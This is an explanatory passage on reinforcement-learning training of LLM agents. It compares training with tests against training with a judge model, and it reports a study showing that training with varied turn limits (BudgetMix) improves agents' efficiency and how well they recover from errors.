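| Tests, and a judge choosing among 3 five-turn segments | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The agent solved 28.0% of the problems before this training. With 500 test problems, the six-point gap between the best version and tests alone is probably real, but the gaps between the three versions with a judge could be due to chance.

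A judge can help train an agent that is already better than it at the task. In one experiment, the judge solved 43% of the problems on its own, and the agent solved 48.0% before training. Training with the judge raised the agent's result to 50.6%, while training with tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. These differences are small.

The judge in these experiments had access to the correct solution, so it could favour actions that led straight to the right file. A judge without the solution might be much less useful. The agent also didn't train on the judge's scores directly, so it had little opportunity to exploit errors in them. Huang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with these scores to future work.

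### What the success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how many turns they need and how many mistakes they make. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* for agents trained on checkable rewards. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved a programming task in at least one of eight attempts, under different turn limits.

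| | 25% of the turns | 50% | All 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.0% | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| After ordinary training with GRPO | 29.2% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| After training with varied turn limits | 38.1% | 54.3% | 61.2% |

Ordinary training helped the agent when it had plenty of turns but made it worse under the tightest turn limit. Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same situations and compared their next actions. In the programming task, training had made the model better at recovering from errors but not at choosing each step. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% when the researchers had just inserted a mistake.

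In this task, an action's score is the share of tests that the code passes at that step. This measure is imperfect because an attempt that mainly reveals what is wrong gets little credit, like a clarifying question that a rater judges without seeing the answer. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a grid game, where they could calculate each move's value exactly, assuming the best possible play afterwards.

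Training with varied turn limits, which Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix, doesn't require a learned judge. The agent knows how many turns it has left and gets no reward if it runs out, so early mistakes make it more likely to lose the reward. With a fixed and generous limit, an agent that repairs a mistake gets the same reward for final success as one that makes none. That may be acceptable for drafting a program, but not for transferring money.
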